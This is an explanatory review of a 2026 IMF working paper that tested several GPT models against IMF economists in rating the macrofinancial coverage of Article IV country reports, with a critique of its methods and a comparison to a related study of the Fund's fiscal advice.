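# The IMF Study of GPT Models as Reviewers of Article IV Reports

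## Article IV reports and the study in brief

*How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (2026), by International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Paola Ganum and Tohid Atashbar, tests whether large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can review the Fund's country reports as its own economists do. These Article IV staff reports describe a member country's economy and policies, usually once a year. Ganum and Atashbar gave several of OpenAI's GPT models 543 reports from 2016 to 2024 and a questionnaire that a group of economists also answered. The questions concern macrofinancial coverage, or how well a report connects the financial sector with the rest of the economy. On yes/no questions about what a 2024 report covers, the more advanced models agreed with the economists 76 to 81 percent of the time. The models also rated the quality of the coverage from 1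 to 4, and in 71 to 75 percent of cases they agreed with the economists on whether a report scored at least 3. Their ratings were higher on average than the economists' and less spread out, so the models often rated weak reports as strong.

The IMF published the paper on 27 February 2026 in its working paper series, which it uses to share research in progress and invite comment. The views in the paper are the authors' own, not those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. The paper comes from the Strategy, Policy, and Review Department, which also prepared the Fund's guidance on writing Article IV reports, but it describes an experiment and does not commit the Fund to using the models.

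The 71 to 75 percent accuracy for ratings is a range across models, with o1 at 75 percent, GPT-5 at 72 and GPT-4.1 at 71. The result for yes/no questions is similar but was scored differently. A yes/no answer is correct when it matches the economists' answer, while a rating is correct when the model and the economists both put the report at 3 or higher, or both put it below 3. A 3.0 from the model and a 4.0 from the economists therefore count as agreement. Both results are for 2024 only. On reports from 2022 and 2023, Ganum and Atashbar found that ratings were 44 to 74 percent accurate and that 72 to 79 percent of yes/no answers matched exactly.

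### How an Article IV report comes about

The reports are named after Article IV of the IMF's founding treaty, which requires every member to consult with the Fund about its exchange rate and domestic economic policies. The IMF's *Guidance Note for Surveillance Under Article IV Consultations* (2022) sets out the procedure. Most members have a consultation every 12 months, with a three-month grace period. Most countries with an IMF lending programme are on a 24-month cycle.

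A consultation begins before the mission, when the country team (the IMF economists who follow that member) asks the authorities for data and writes a Policy Note. This internal document sets out the issues the team plans to raise and the advice it plans to give. Other departments comment on the note, and the Fund's management clears it.

The team then conducts the mission, a set of meetings in person or by video. It talks mainly with officials, but also with companies, civil society groups and other organisations. It collects new data, settles its analysis and advice, and discusses a concluding statement with the authorities at a final meeting. The IMF (2026) announced the end of one such mission, to the Philippines, on 25 September.

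After the mission, the team writes the staff report, which contains its assessment of the country's policies and the authorities' views on that assessment. Other departments review the draft, and management must clear it before it goes to the Board. IMF rules forbid staff to negotiate the report with the authorities or show them a draft, although staff may share tables, charts and other factual material to check its accuracy.

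The Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries, then considers the report. The director for the country under review issues a statement, the other directors examine the country's policies, and staff answer their questions. The chair closes the consultation by summing up the directors' views. The Fund's norm is to hold the meeting within 65 days of the end of the talks, or 90 days for the poorer countries that qualify for its cheapest loans. For some reports, the directors endorse the staff's appraisal without meeting. In September 2026 the Board concluded its consultation with Algeria, and the IMF (2026) reported robust growth alongside large deficits that had depleted fiscal buffers.

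Publication, the last step, requires the member's consent, which the Fund presumes it will get, and a government can ask for market-sensitive passages to be deleted. Ganum and Atashbar used published reports, so the models worked on texts that had already been through drafting, departmental review and the Board. The results therefore do not directly measure how the models would perform on a draft.

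### What macrofinancial coverage means

Macrofinancial linkages are the channels through which the financial sector and the rest of the economy affect each other. If house prices fall sharply, for example, some households stop repaying their mortgages, and their houses are no longer worth enough to cover the loans. The banks take losses, their capital shrinks, and they lend less. Firms put off investment and households spend less, so output falls. People who lose their jobs then default too, forced sales push house prices down further, and the banks lose more money.

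Economists call the role of collateral in this chain the financial accelerator. Lenders cannot fully check what borrowers will do with the money, so they rely on assets they can seize. A fall in the price of those assets therefore cuts off credit to people who could otherwise have borrowed. The IMF's *Approaches to Macrofinancial Surveillance in Article IV Reports* (2017) gives Canada as an example. In 2016 the country team used a model of the whole economy to examine how much worse a fall in house prices would be if it coincided with a shock from abroad or tighter financial conditions.

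A report can contain every fact in such a chain and still miss the linkage. It might give house prices in one paragraph, bank capital in another and the growth forecast in a third, with nothing to connect them. The IMF wants its staff to make the connection in three parts of the report:

- in the baseline, which is the main forecast (can the banks supply the credit that the growth forecast assumes?);
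- in the discussion of risks (what would a fall in house prices do to the banks, and what would the banks' losses then do to output?);
- in the policy advice (would the measures that staff recommend, such as a cap on mortgages relative to the value of the house, reduce that risk?).

The ratings in Ganum and Atashbar's study follow the same division. Each part gets a score, and the overall score is the average of those scores.

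The linkages that matter vary by country, so the reports are hard to review by rote. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2016, the IMF team found that farming received only about 5 percent of credit although it made up almost a quarter of the economy. The team for Mexico in 2015 worried that banks were lending too little, and estimated that bank credit was 40 to 80 percent below the level that the country's fundamentals warranted. In Samoa, the issue was who did the lending, because credit from public institutions had replaced bank credit after a cyclone in 2012. None of these cases involves the housing market, so a reviewer who marked the reports down for leaving out house prices would be applying the wrong standard. The IMF warns staff more than once in its guidance not to treat it as a checklist.

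### Why the IMF began to require it

For decades economists developed macroeconomics and finance largely as separate subjects. The 2008 global financial crisis showed why this was a problem. In its 2017 paper, the IMF said a key reason many institutions, itself included, did not foresee the crisis was an imperfect understanding of macrofinancial linkages.

One response was to give more weight to the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), the IMF's separate in-depth examination of a country's financial system. The Fund made these assessments mandatory for 29 economies whose financial systems matter most to the rest of the world, and by 2022 it counted 47 jurisdictions in that group. An FSAP is much more detailed than an Article IV team's analysis can be, including in its stress tests, which estimate how financial institutions would fare in a severe downturn. But FSAPs do not take place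 every year, so between assessments the country team has to update the findings with simpler tools and, above all, work out what they mean for growth, public finances and policy.

When the Fund reviewed its surveillance in 2014, a survey of Article IV reports found that only a third explored macrofinancial linkages in depth, though most stated a conclusion about financial stability. Three years later, the IMF said that the financial analysis tended to be partial and backward-looking, and had little connection with the report's discussion of the outlook, risks and policies. The unconnected paragraphs on house prices, bank capital and growth have the same fault, which a count of topics would not detect.

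In late 2014 the Fund's management set out to make the financial sector a regular part of all Article IV reports. It started in 2015 with a group of 24 economies and expanded the group to 66 in 2016. The 2017 paper reviewed the first results, mainly using the 43 reports from this group that had reached the Board by July 2016. After the Board discussed it, the IMF (2017) announced that the directors supported extending the approach step by step to all members. The directors also thought staff needed to pay more attention to how the financial sector would affect the outlook for credit and output, analyse the economic effects of financial shocks more deeply, and obtain better data.

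The 2022 guidance note made part of this programme a formal requirement, so every report must now present "a well-articulated view about systemic risk". Systemic risk is the danger that damage to the financial system disrupts the services it provides and seriously harms the wider economy. The IMF expects each report to state explicitly how well the country's financial system would withstand a shock, using figures where the data allow and judgement otherwise.

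The 543 reports in Ganum and Atashbar's study fall on both sides of this change. Of these, 221 date from 2016 to 2019, when the Fund was still spreading the practice among its country teams, and 322 from 2022 to 2024. The reports may well have improved in between, which complicates any comparison of the models' results across years.

The rules may soon change again. In April 2026 the committee of ministers and central bank governors that advises the Fund was still waiting for a new Comprehensive Surveillance Review, according to its chair's statement (IMF, 2026). The review is to set priorities for surveillance of all 191 members. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* gave the deadline as the Annual Meetings in Bangkok in October 2026.

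### Language models, prompts and reasoning

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage will continue. It produces an answer by predicting one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The choice of each token is usually partly random, so the same question can produce somewhat different answers on different runs. After this initial training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people find helpful. Ganum and Atashbar suspect that this later training is one reason for the generous ratings.

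The prompt is the text a user gives the model to work from. In this study, it contained general instructions, definitions of macrofinancial coverage, guidance on what to look for in each question, and the questions. The report accompanied it as a PDF file. The prompt matters a good deal because a model trained on general text may not use a rating of 2 or 3 the way an IMF economist does. Ganum and Atashbar later switched to a few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples. Their examples paired excerpts from stronger and weaker reports with the economists' ratings and the reasons for them.

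OpenAI trained o1, a reasoning model, to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more time and computation but helps with questions that have several parts. GPT-5, released in August 2025 and the newest model in the study, does the same when a question seems to need it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, though GPT-4.1 can take in up to a million tokens at once, more than enough for a full report. Both abilities are relevant because, as Ganum and Atashbar point out, a reviewer has to follow an argument across the whole document and check, for example, whether the risks identified in the risk assessment come up again in the policy advice many pages later.

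## The questions, the reports and the models

### The sample

Ganum and Atashbar needed reports with a human rating to compare against, and they had 543. They left out 2020 and 2021, the pandemic years. The rest break down by income group as follows:

| Income group | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 10 | 20 | 17 | 18 | 25 | 34 | 34 | 158 |
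| Emerging markets | 15 | 31 | 36 | 30 | 32 | 54 | 61 | 259 |
| Low-income countries | 10 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 14 | 30 | 38 | 126 |
| All | 35 | 59 | 63 | 64 | 71 | 118 | 133 | 543 |

The sample grew from 35 reports in 2016 to 133 in 2024, although the Fund's output did not grow at that rate. *Reading the Fund*, a study of the IMF's fiscal advice by Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek (2026), found that the IMF has typically published 120 to 140 Article IV reports a year in recent years, with little variation. The 2024 reports are therefore close to a full year's output, while the 2016 reports are roughly a quarter of one. Ganum and Atashbar describe their material as the universe of published reports, which is about right for 2024, but they do not explain how the Fund chose the earlier reports for rating.

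The share of reports from low-income countries also rose, from 14 percent in 2017 (8 of 59) to 29 percent in 2024 (38 of 133). Both economists and models tend to rate those countries' reports lower, so a difference in ratings between years can partly reflect the mix of countries.

The reports cover 182 countries, with about three reports each. The models answered the yes/no questions for every year, but the economists' yes/no answers exist only for 2022 to 2024. That leaves 322 reports, or 12,880 answers per model, for the yes/no comparison.

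### The questionnaire

Three questions ask for a rating, one each for the baseline, the risk assessment and the policy advice. Because the scale moves in steps of 0.1, each rating can take 31 values, and the overall rating, their average, can take 91. A report with 3.6 for its baseline, 3.4 for its risk assessment and 2.0 for its policy advice gets 3.0 overall, which counts as strong despite the weak policy advice. Ganum and Atashbar do not publish a description of what separates a 2 from a 3.

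The other 40 are yes-or-no questions. They come from an internal Fund survey and are confidential, so Ganum and Atashbar identify them only by number in their charts. They do name the topics, which include systemic risk, the use of FSAP findings, analytical tools, emerging issues, policy recommendations, and sectoral, structural and time-varying vulnerabilities.

The paper mentions in passing questions on whether the report identifies weaknesses in the banking sector, covers money laundering and the financing of terrorism, recommends changes to regulation and supervision, and uses financial sector indicators. Ganum and Atashbar describe two questions in more detail. A15 is about climate-related financial risks, and A28 is about whether the report covers financial sector policies that are not on a predefined list.

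Questions A15 and A28 show that a yes/no question can still call for judgement. A report on an island state may discuss cyclones at length without mentioning their effect on the banks, and a reviewer has to recognise that this does not answer A15. For A28, the reviewer must decide how much discussion of, say, deposit insurance counts as coverage. Ganum and Atashbar therefore sort the questions into factual and open-ended ones, and into simple and complex ones, but they do not publish the list.

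The number of questions is slightly unclear. The three ratings and 40 yes/no questions add up to 43, but the paper's statistical analysis of the 2024 results uses 24,206 answers from four models on 133 reports, an average of 45.5 answers per model for each report. Ganum and Atashbar do not explain the difference.

### From PDF to spreadsheet

Ganum and Atashbar used a program to send the questions and each report to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software use another. The models ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Four of the models processed every report in the sample, for a total of more than 2,100 readings.

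The program sends the model each report as a PDF, together with the prompt. The model answers the yes/no questions and must support each answer with a direct quotation from the report and a justification. For a 2024 report on an emerging market with a housing boom, for example, it might answer yes to the question on banking weaknesses, quote a sentence about the banks' mortgage lending and explain why that sentence is relevant.

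The ratings work the same way. In an invented example, the model rates the baseline 3.2, the risks 3.1 and the policy advice 2.7, with reasons for each, and the overall rating is 3.0. If the economists had given the report 2.6, the model would have rated a weak report as strong, and its rating would count as wrong in the study. The model puts all its output for each report into a separate Excel file with a prescribed layout.

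When the model answers yes and supplies a quotation, a reviewer can look it up in a minute instead of having to read the report to check the answer. Quotations help less when the model answers no, since a quotation cannot prove that something is missing from a long document.

Ganum and Atashbar do not state several settings needed to reproduce the procedure, including the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and whether the models received the charts as images or only the text. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) point out in *Large Language Models* that users of many reasoning models cannot set the temperature, so some randomness is unavoidable. Ganum and Atashbar reran part of the test to see how much the answers changed.

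### The models

The models differ mainly in how much text they can handle at once, when their training data end, and whether they reason in steps before answering. The technical details below come from OpenAI's pages on *GPT-4o*, *o1*, *GPT-4.1 mini* and *GPT-5*, and from its announcement *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Training data end | Reasons in steps first | Prompt | Reports |
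|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | October 2023 | No | Original | All years |
| o1 | 200,000 | October 2023 | Yes | Revised | All years |
| GPT-4.1 | About 1 million | June 2024 | No | Revised | All years |
| GPT-4.1-mini | About 1 million | June 2024 | No | Not stated | 2024 |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | September 2024 | Yes | Revised | All years |

The context window has to hold the report, the prompt and the answer. At roughly 700 tokens per page, GPT-4o's window holds about 180 pages, so most reports should fit, although dense tables use more tokens. Ganum and Atashbar suggest that GPT-4.1 did well partly because it lost less text to truncation. That is plausible, but they do not say that GPT-4o ever received a truncated report.

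Developers who use GPT-5 through the API get the reasoning model itself and choose how much effort it makes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). Ganum and Atashbar mistakenly describe it as a system that automatically switches between quick answers and longer reasoning, which is a feature of ChatGPT, and they use this to explain its results. They ran the model at medium effort, the default, and at high effort, for which they show results for 2023 and 2024. The results were similar, so more computation did not bring the model noticeably closer to the economists.

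It is also uncertain which small model they tested. In the text they call it GPT-4.1-mini but describe a model released in July 2024. Microsoft dates its version of GPT-4o-mini to that month and GPT-4.1-mini to April 2025. The small model's results on the 2024 reports resembled GPT-4o's and were worse than those of the larger new models.

The models also differ in price, though the paper gives no costs. OpenAI lists o1 at $15 per million input tokens and GPT-5 at $1.25. If each report takes 100,000 tokens, the input for all 543 would cost about $815 with o1 and $68 with GPT-5, both much less than having economists read the reports.

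All the models come from one developer. Ganum and Atashbar used the models available to them at the Fund and say that infrastructure constraints ruled out Claude, Gemini and open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral. The results therefore cannot show whether another developer's models would be as generous, or would rate the same reports generously. Comparing models from different developers was possible elsewhere in the Fund soon afterwards. Amgalan and colleagues, two of whom work at the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash classify the advice in 5,618 Article IV reports and took the majority answer.

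### The original and the revised prompt

GPT-4o used the original prompt. This prompt included the instruction "your task is to read the pdf staff report" but did not assign the model a role, such as that of an expert in macrofinancial issues.

For o1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Ganum and Atashbar made four changes:

- They added the worked examples of low and high ratings.
- They allowed longer justifications.
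- They asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer, so that reviewers could check the least certain answers first.
- They reworked the instructions for some yes/no questions, especially those on which model and economists had often disagreed.

GPT-4o was 59 percent accurate on the 2024 ratings, against 71 to 75 percent for the newer models. But the prompt changed along with the model, so the gain could come from either or both. Separating the two effects would have required running GPT-4o with the revised prompt and one of the newer models with the original, and Ganum and Atashbar report neither combination.

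The small model's results might have helped here, but Ganum and Atashbar do not say which prompt they used for it. If they gave it the revised prompt and it still did no better than GPT-4o, the prompt alone was not enough, at least for a weaker model.

In the paper's analysis of the 2024 answers, o1 and GPT-5 were more likely than GPT-4.1 to match the economists exactly. All three used the revised prompt, so this advantage comes from the models. GPT-4o, which used the original prompt, was not statistically different from GPT-4.1. Most of these answers are to yes/no questions, so for those, changing from GPT-4o with the original prompt to GPT-4.1 with the revised one brought no detectable gain.

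On the ratings, however, GPT-4.1 was 12 points more accurate than GPT-4o. The worked examples could plausibly explain the difference, since they concerned only the ratings, but GPT-4.1 may simply be better at rating long documents.

Another problem is that Ganum and Atashbar seem to have tested the revised prompt on the same reports they used to improve it. They could only know which yes/no questions had low match rates by comparing GPT-4o's answers with the economists'. Instructions written to fix those disagreements may work better on these reports than on new ones. The usual safeguard is to develop the prompt on some of the reports and keep the rest for the final test, but the paper mentions no such split.

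Ganum and Atashbar also do not say whether they removed the reports used as worked examples from the test. If they did not, the model was given part of the answer for those reports. The direct effect is probably small, because six example reports, all from 2024, would be 4.5 percent of that year's sample and could add at most 4.5 percentage points to its accuracy. The tailored instructions are a bigger concern because they applied to every report.

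### Reports the models may have seen in training

Because the reports are public, some of the 543 may well have been in the models' training data. OpenAI does not publish a list of what that data includes, so outsiders cannot check.

How much this matters depends on the task. Ludwig and colleagues distinguish between using a model to predict an outcome and using it to measure something in a text. For prediction, they require that the test data not overlap with the training data, because a model that predicts share prices from old headlines may reproduce price movements from its training data. For measurement, they mainly require that people also label a sample of the texts, so that researchers can estimate the model's errors and correct for them. They found that without such a sample, changing the model or the wording of the prompt could change the size, the statistical significance and even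 the sign of a result.

Ganum and Atashbar's design is strong for testing how well models rate reports, because they have human ratings for every report in the study. Amgalan and colleagues checked 105 randomly chosen cases out of more than 5,600. The human ratings were also internal to the Fund, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them. If a report itself was in a model's training data, that would only have exposed the model to text that the prompt includes anyway.

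A model's training data could still have helped it indirectly. The IMF's 2017 paper on macrofinancial surveillance is public and discusses some of the early reports as examples, so the data may include the Fund's opinion of them. The data may also cover later events. If a country's banks failed two years after a report, a model trained on that news could mark the report down for missing the danger, which a reviewer at the time could not have done.

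The results give no sign that exposure to the reports in training raised the scores. The training data of GPT-4o and o1 end in October 2023, before any of the 2024 reports came out. If exposure helped, these models should have done worse on the 2024 reports than on older ones. Instead, o1's ratings were 75 percent accurate for the 2024 reports and 44 to 50 percent accurate for those from 2016 to 2019. This is weak evidence, because the share of strong reports also changed and accuracy depends heavily on that share. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are harder to judge, since their training data run into 2024 and may include some of that year's reports.

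### Rebuilding the test

An outsider could repeat the general design but not the study itself. The reports are public, but the wording of most questions, the full prompts and the economists' answers are not. Amgalan and colleagues, by contrast, print their full prompt and sample outputs in an appendix. Their models matched the human coders in over 90 percent of the cases checked. Their task was easier, though, because the models had to classify the IMF's budget advice to a government as tightening or loosening, and in the full data the near-term advice was to tighten 83 percent of the time.

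Even the Fund would now struggle to repeat the test exactly. Microsoft scheduled o1 for retirement from Azure in July 2026, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini for October, and GPT-5 for February 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists planned shutdowns on the company's own API for o1 and the first version of GPT-4o in October 2026 and for GPT-5 on 11 December. Microsoft lists three versions of GPT-4o, and Ganum and Atashbar do not specify which one they used.

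## Finding what a report says

Extraction means finding out whether a text covers a given topic, and the study tests it with 40 yes/no questions. To answer one, a reviewer has to recognise the topic in whatever words the report uses and decide whether the report says enough about it to count. Judging the quality of the analysis is a separate task. For example, a report that mentions the risk of falling house prices in one unsupported sentence might get a yes for covering that risk and a low rating for its risk assessment.

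Both tasks give the model a document to work from. When a user asks a chatbot for a country's growth rate without supplying a source, the model has to recall the figure from its training. IMF statisticians tried a very similar request in 2026, and most of the answers were wrong, so a good result on extraction is no reason to trust a model's recall.

### Agreement on the yes/no questions

For the 2024 reports, the four main models gave the same answer as the economists about 75 to 81 percent of the time:

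| Model | Exact match, 2024 | Matches per report (of 40), 2024 | Exact match, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 75% | 30 | Similar to 2024 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 30.5 | 71.5% |
| o1 | 80.6% | 32 | About 77% |
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 32.5 | 79.2% |

The four models agreed with the economists at similar rates. GPT-5 agreed with them on two or three more questions per report than GPT-4o, the oldest model, but still disagreed on seven or eight. The gap between GPT-5 and o1 was about 37 answers out of 5,320.

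The 81 percent agreement is hard to judge because Ganum and Atashbar do not publish how often the economists answered yes. If the economists did so 80 percent of the time, a program that answered yes to every question without reading the reports would match them 80 percent of the time. If their answers were evenly divided, the same program would match them only 50 percent of the time, and 81 percent would be a good result.

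Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the model and the economists each answered yes half of the time, chance would produce 50 percent agreement, and a match rate of 81 percent would give a kappa of 0.62. If each answered yes 85 percent of the time, chance agreement would be 74.5 percent and kappa only about 0.25. The economists' and models' yes shares for each question would be enough to calculate kappa without revealing the confidential wording.

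Ganum and Atashbar also leave out precision and recall for these questions, arguing that yes/no answers have no positive or negative class. This is unconvincing, because when the question is whether a report covers something, yes is the natural positive answer. They treat it that way elsewhere in the paper, where they add up the yes answers to measure how comprehensive a report is and call some of the models' wrong "no" answers false negatives.

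Randomness explains a small part of the disagreement. Ganum and Atashbar ran a balanced sample of 35 countries' reports a second time, and GPT-4.1 repeated its yes/no answer in 93 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 87 percent. When two runs conflict on a yes/no question, exactly one of them matches the economists, so GPT-4.1's 7 percent of conflicts account for about 3.5 points of disagreement per run, out of a total of nearly 24. The other 20 or so points come from answers that the model would probably give again, so taking the majority answer from several runs would not remove them.

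### Which questions produce a match

Ganum and Atashbar fitted a probit model, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to find out what makes a language model's answer more likely to match the economists' answer. The probit model gives each answer a score by adding up the effects of characteristics such as the language model that produced it, the type of question and the country's income group. It then uses the bell curve to convert the score into the probability of a match.

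They fitted several versions to 24,206 answers on the 2024 reports. From these they calculated the average probability of a match for each kind of question, with the other characteristics left as they were. Factual questions come out at 80 percent and open-ended ones at 71 percent. By topic, the results are:

| Topic | Predicted probability of a match |
|---|---|
| General information | 97% |
| Analytical tools | 84% |
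| Use of FSAP findings | 84% |
| Time-varying vulnerabilities | 81% |
| Emerging issues | 79% |
| Policies | 76% |
| Sectoral vulnerabilities | 75% |
| Systemic risk | 73% |
| Structural vulnerabilities | 62% |
| Ratings of macrofinancial coverage | 7% |

The 97 percent for general information may come from extra items on the form, since the paper's list of what the 40 questions cover does not include this topic. Extra items would help explain why the analysis has more answers per report than the published questionnaire accounts for.

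Among the yes/no topics, the models were weakest on structural vulnerabilities. They matched the economists 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. Ganum and Atashbar do not explain this result. One possible reason is that reports often describe a structural feature without calling it a weakness. For example, a report may note that three banks hold most of a country's deposits and leave the reader to decide whether that is a warning.

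Simple questions have an 81 percent chance of a match and complex ones 56 percent. This comparison is misleading because the complex group appears to include the ratings, which almost never match exactly. When Ganum and Atashbar also account for the type of question, the estimated advantage of simple questions shrinks by about four fifths. For a typical yes/no question, the remaining advantage is about four percentage points.

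Matches are also less likely for emerging markets and low-income countries than for advanced economies. The estimates imply a difference of roughly four to five points on a typical yes/no question. Ganum and Atashbar do not look into the cause.

### Why ratings almost never match exactly

The 7 percent for ratings is so low in large part because a rating has 31 possible values, while a yes/no question has two possible answers. If the economists gave a report 3.3, a model that gives it 3.2 is counted as wrong, and so is a model that gives it 1.5.

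If a model's ratings were always within half a point of the economists' and spread evenly across the eleven values in that range, they would match exactly only 9 percent of the time, though few people would call the model a bad judge. The real models' ratings were further from the economists' and tended to be higher, which made exact matches rarer. So the 7 percent match rate reflects both the models' judgment and the scale, and we can't tell from that figure alone how much is due to each.

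Exact matches on the overall rating, which can take 91 values, were rarer still. In 2024, GPT-4o and o1 each matched 5 percent of the ratings, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 matched none. Yet GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4o at telling strong reports from weak ones. It would be fairer to compare the yes/no results with ratings that are also reduced to two possible answers, as they are in the study's accuracy measure.

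### Two hard cases

Ganum and Atashbar describe two yes/no questions, A28 and A15, on which models and economists disagreed. They found no significant cases of a model inventing facts. The models quoted accurately, and the problem was how they interpreted the quotations.

Question A28 is whether a report covers financial sector policies outside a predefined list. The models often answered yes and cited passages on fintech, deposit insurance, payment systems, financial inclusion, crypto regulation or gender in finance. The economists generally answered no because they did not consider such passages a "substantive discussion of other financial policies in the report".

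If a report has one sentence welcoming a planned deposit insurance scheme, the literal answer to question A28 is yes. But a long report will nearly always mention some policy that is not on the list, so on that reading almost every report gets a yes and the Fund learns nothing from the answers. The economists seem to have applied a stricter standard, and Ganum and Atashbar suggest that the models may have lacked it. If so, adding a sentence to the prompt might fix much of the problem, for example by requiring that the report analyse the policy or make a recommendation about it. Ganum and Atashbar rewrote the instructions for some questions with low match rates, but they do not say whether A28 was one of them.

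Question A15 is whether a report covers climate-related financial risks. GPT-4o sometimes answered yes if the report mentioned the country's vulnerability to climate change at all. The newer models were better at separating climate policy from risks to the financial sector, and they correctly answered no when a report discussed only climate policy, even at length. When they answered yes, they cited green finance, an assessment of how climate change would affect the banks, or a link between a climate event and the level of bad loans.

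When the newer models still erred on A15, they mostly answered no where the economists thought the report did cover the risk.

A match rate does not show whether a model overcounts or undercounts. Suppose 40 of 100 reports cover climate-related financial risk. One model finds all 40 but wrongly adds 15 others, and a second model misses 15 of the 40 and adds none. Both match the economists 85 percent of the time, but anyone tracking the Fund's work on climate would count 55 reports that cover the risk with the first model and 25 with the second.

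The newer models' errors are also harder to catch, because when a model wrongly answers "no," it cites no passage for a reviewer to check.

### How much the stated confidence is worth

On the yes/no questions for 2024, the models' average confidence in their own answers compares with the match rates as follows:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Exact match | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
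| o1 | About 81% | 80.6% | About 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 76.3% | About 10 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 81.3% | About 7 |

If the economists were right, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were overconfident. GPT-4.1's confidence scores were also higher than o1's, even though it matched the economists less often, so the scores can't be used to choose between models.

A model's average confidence can equal its match rate, as o1's does, without the model being well calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 90 percent of the answers given a confidence of 90 are correct, about 60 percent of those given 60, and so on. Suppose o1 had given half of its answers a confidence of 95 and the other half 67, and 81 percent of each half were correct. Its average confidence would still equal its match rate, but the scores would be useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

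To test calibration, Ganum and Atashbar would have to group the answers by stated confidence and calculate the match rate within each group. They have the data for this but report only averages. Average confidence was high on matters that most reports cover, such as weaknesses in the banking sector, money laundering, and regulation and supervision. It was lower on open-ended questions, as it should be, but only slightly, even though the predicted chance of a match was nine points lower for these than for factual questions. Without the test, it is unclear how much a reviewer would gain by checking the least confident answers first.

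It is also unclear what the confidence score refers to. On A28, a model could correctly report high confidence that a report mentions deposit insurance and still disagree with the economists about whether the mention counts. The model would flag its answer with a low score only if it took the economists' standard into account.

### Fiscal advice in thousands of reports

Amgalan and colleagues used language models to extract the Fund's advice on government budgets from a much larger set of Article IV reports. The November 2025 version of their study covers 3,115 reports on 193 countries from 1998 to 2023. No existing dataset recorded this advice for the whole membership over such a long period.

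Three models, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, read each text and classified the staff's advice as tighten, neutral, loosen or unclear. They did this separately for the near-term budget (the current and following year), the medium-term budget (two to five years), monetary policy and macroprudential policy (rules that protect the financial system as a whole). For macroprudential policy, the study combined neutral and unclear. It used the majority answer, and o1 decided the rare three-way splits.

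The models received only the Staff Appraisal, the few pages in which staff set out their own views and advice. Early models could not handle much more text, but Amgalan and colleagues found the restriction still useful with later models because the rest of the report sometimes distracted them. Ganum and Atashbar could not limit the text this way because their questions concern the whole report.

The prompt defines each category and gives rules for awkward cases. If the staff endorse the government's plans, for example, the model should classify the plans. If the advice depends on events, the model should classify the advice for the more likely scenario. The 2019 report on Ireland recommended small budget surpluses, but also a possible stimulus if Britain left the European Union without a deal. All three models chose "tighten". They disagreed on macroprudential policy, where staff thought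 the current settings were appropriate but wanted additional tools. Two models classified this as tightening, while o1 classified it as neutral or unclear. As with A28, the models interpreted the same passage differently.

Even a detailed prompt can contain an error. As published, the prompt defines loosening as an increase in the cyclically adjusted primary balance, which is tightening. Its examples of loosening, such as stimulus spending and higher deficits, are correct, and the models seem to have followed those.

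To check the results, the three authors each classified 105 randomly chosen cases by hand and took their majority answer as correct. The models matched it in 86 percent of cases for budget advice at both horizons, and in 66 percent for monetary policy. Most disagreements concerned cautious or ambiguous wording. In about a third of them, the authors had chosen "unclear" where the models gave a definite answer, although the prompt explicitly allowed "unclear".

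Unlike the yes/no results in Ganum and Atashbar's study, these can be compared with a constant answer, at least roughly:

| Type of advice | Models' match with the authors | Match from always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, near term | 86% | 70–74% |
| Budget, medium term | 86% | 83–87% |
| Monetary policy | 66% | About 37% |

The ranges are there because the published shares for the 105 cases do not add up to 100 and may be counts. The monetary policy figure is the least certain because the share for "neutral", the constant answer, comes from the models' own labels for all 3,115 reports.

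The comparison reverses the impression the match rates give. On medium-term budget advice, the models did about as well as a program that always answers "tighten". On monetary policy, where they seem to have done worst, they did far better than any constant answer. Amgalan and colleagues argue that the overall match rate is the most transparent measure for a task that involves interpretation. That may be true, but readers still need a baseline to interpret it. The same reversal could occur in Ganum and Atashbar's study, where 84 percent on analytical tools may be less impressive than 62 percent on structural vulnerabilities.

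The models' confidence was again a poor guide to their accuracy. Median confidence scores were in the 80s or higher across the policy areas, including monetary policy, where the models agreed with the authors only two thirds of the time.

The study's main finding is that the Fund's near-term budget advice is countercyclical. When an economy's output rises by one percentage point relative to its sustainable level, the probability that staff recommend tightening rises by about one percentage point. The pattern is strongest for advanced economies and has strengthened since the 2008 crisis. Even so, 72 percent of near-term recommendations and 93 percent of medium-term ones were to tighten.

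A finding like this can hold even if a fair number of the labels are wrong. Errors unrelated to the state of the economy mostly make the pattern look weaker than it is. But in a review of a single report, a wrong answer is an error about one country, and no other answers offset it.

### Chatbots and official statistics

*StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), from the IMF's Statistics Department, is much less favourable about a different task, supplying official statistics. It finds that general chatbots are poor at this, though good at summarising text. Their wrong figures are dangerous because they tend to look reasonable. A user who sees growth of 2.1 percent instead of 2.4 has no reason to suspect a mistake.

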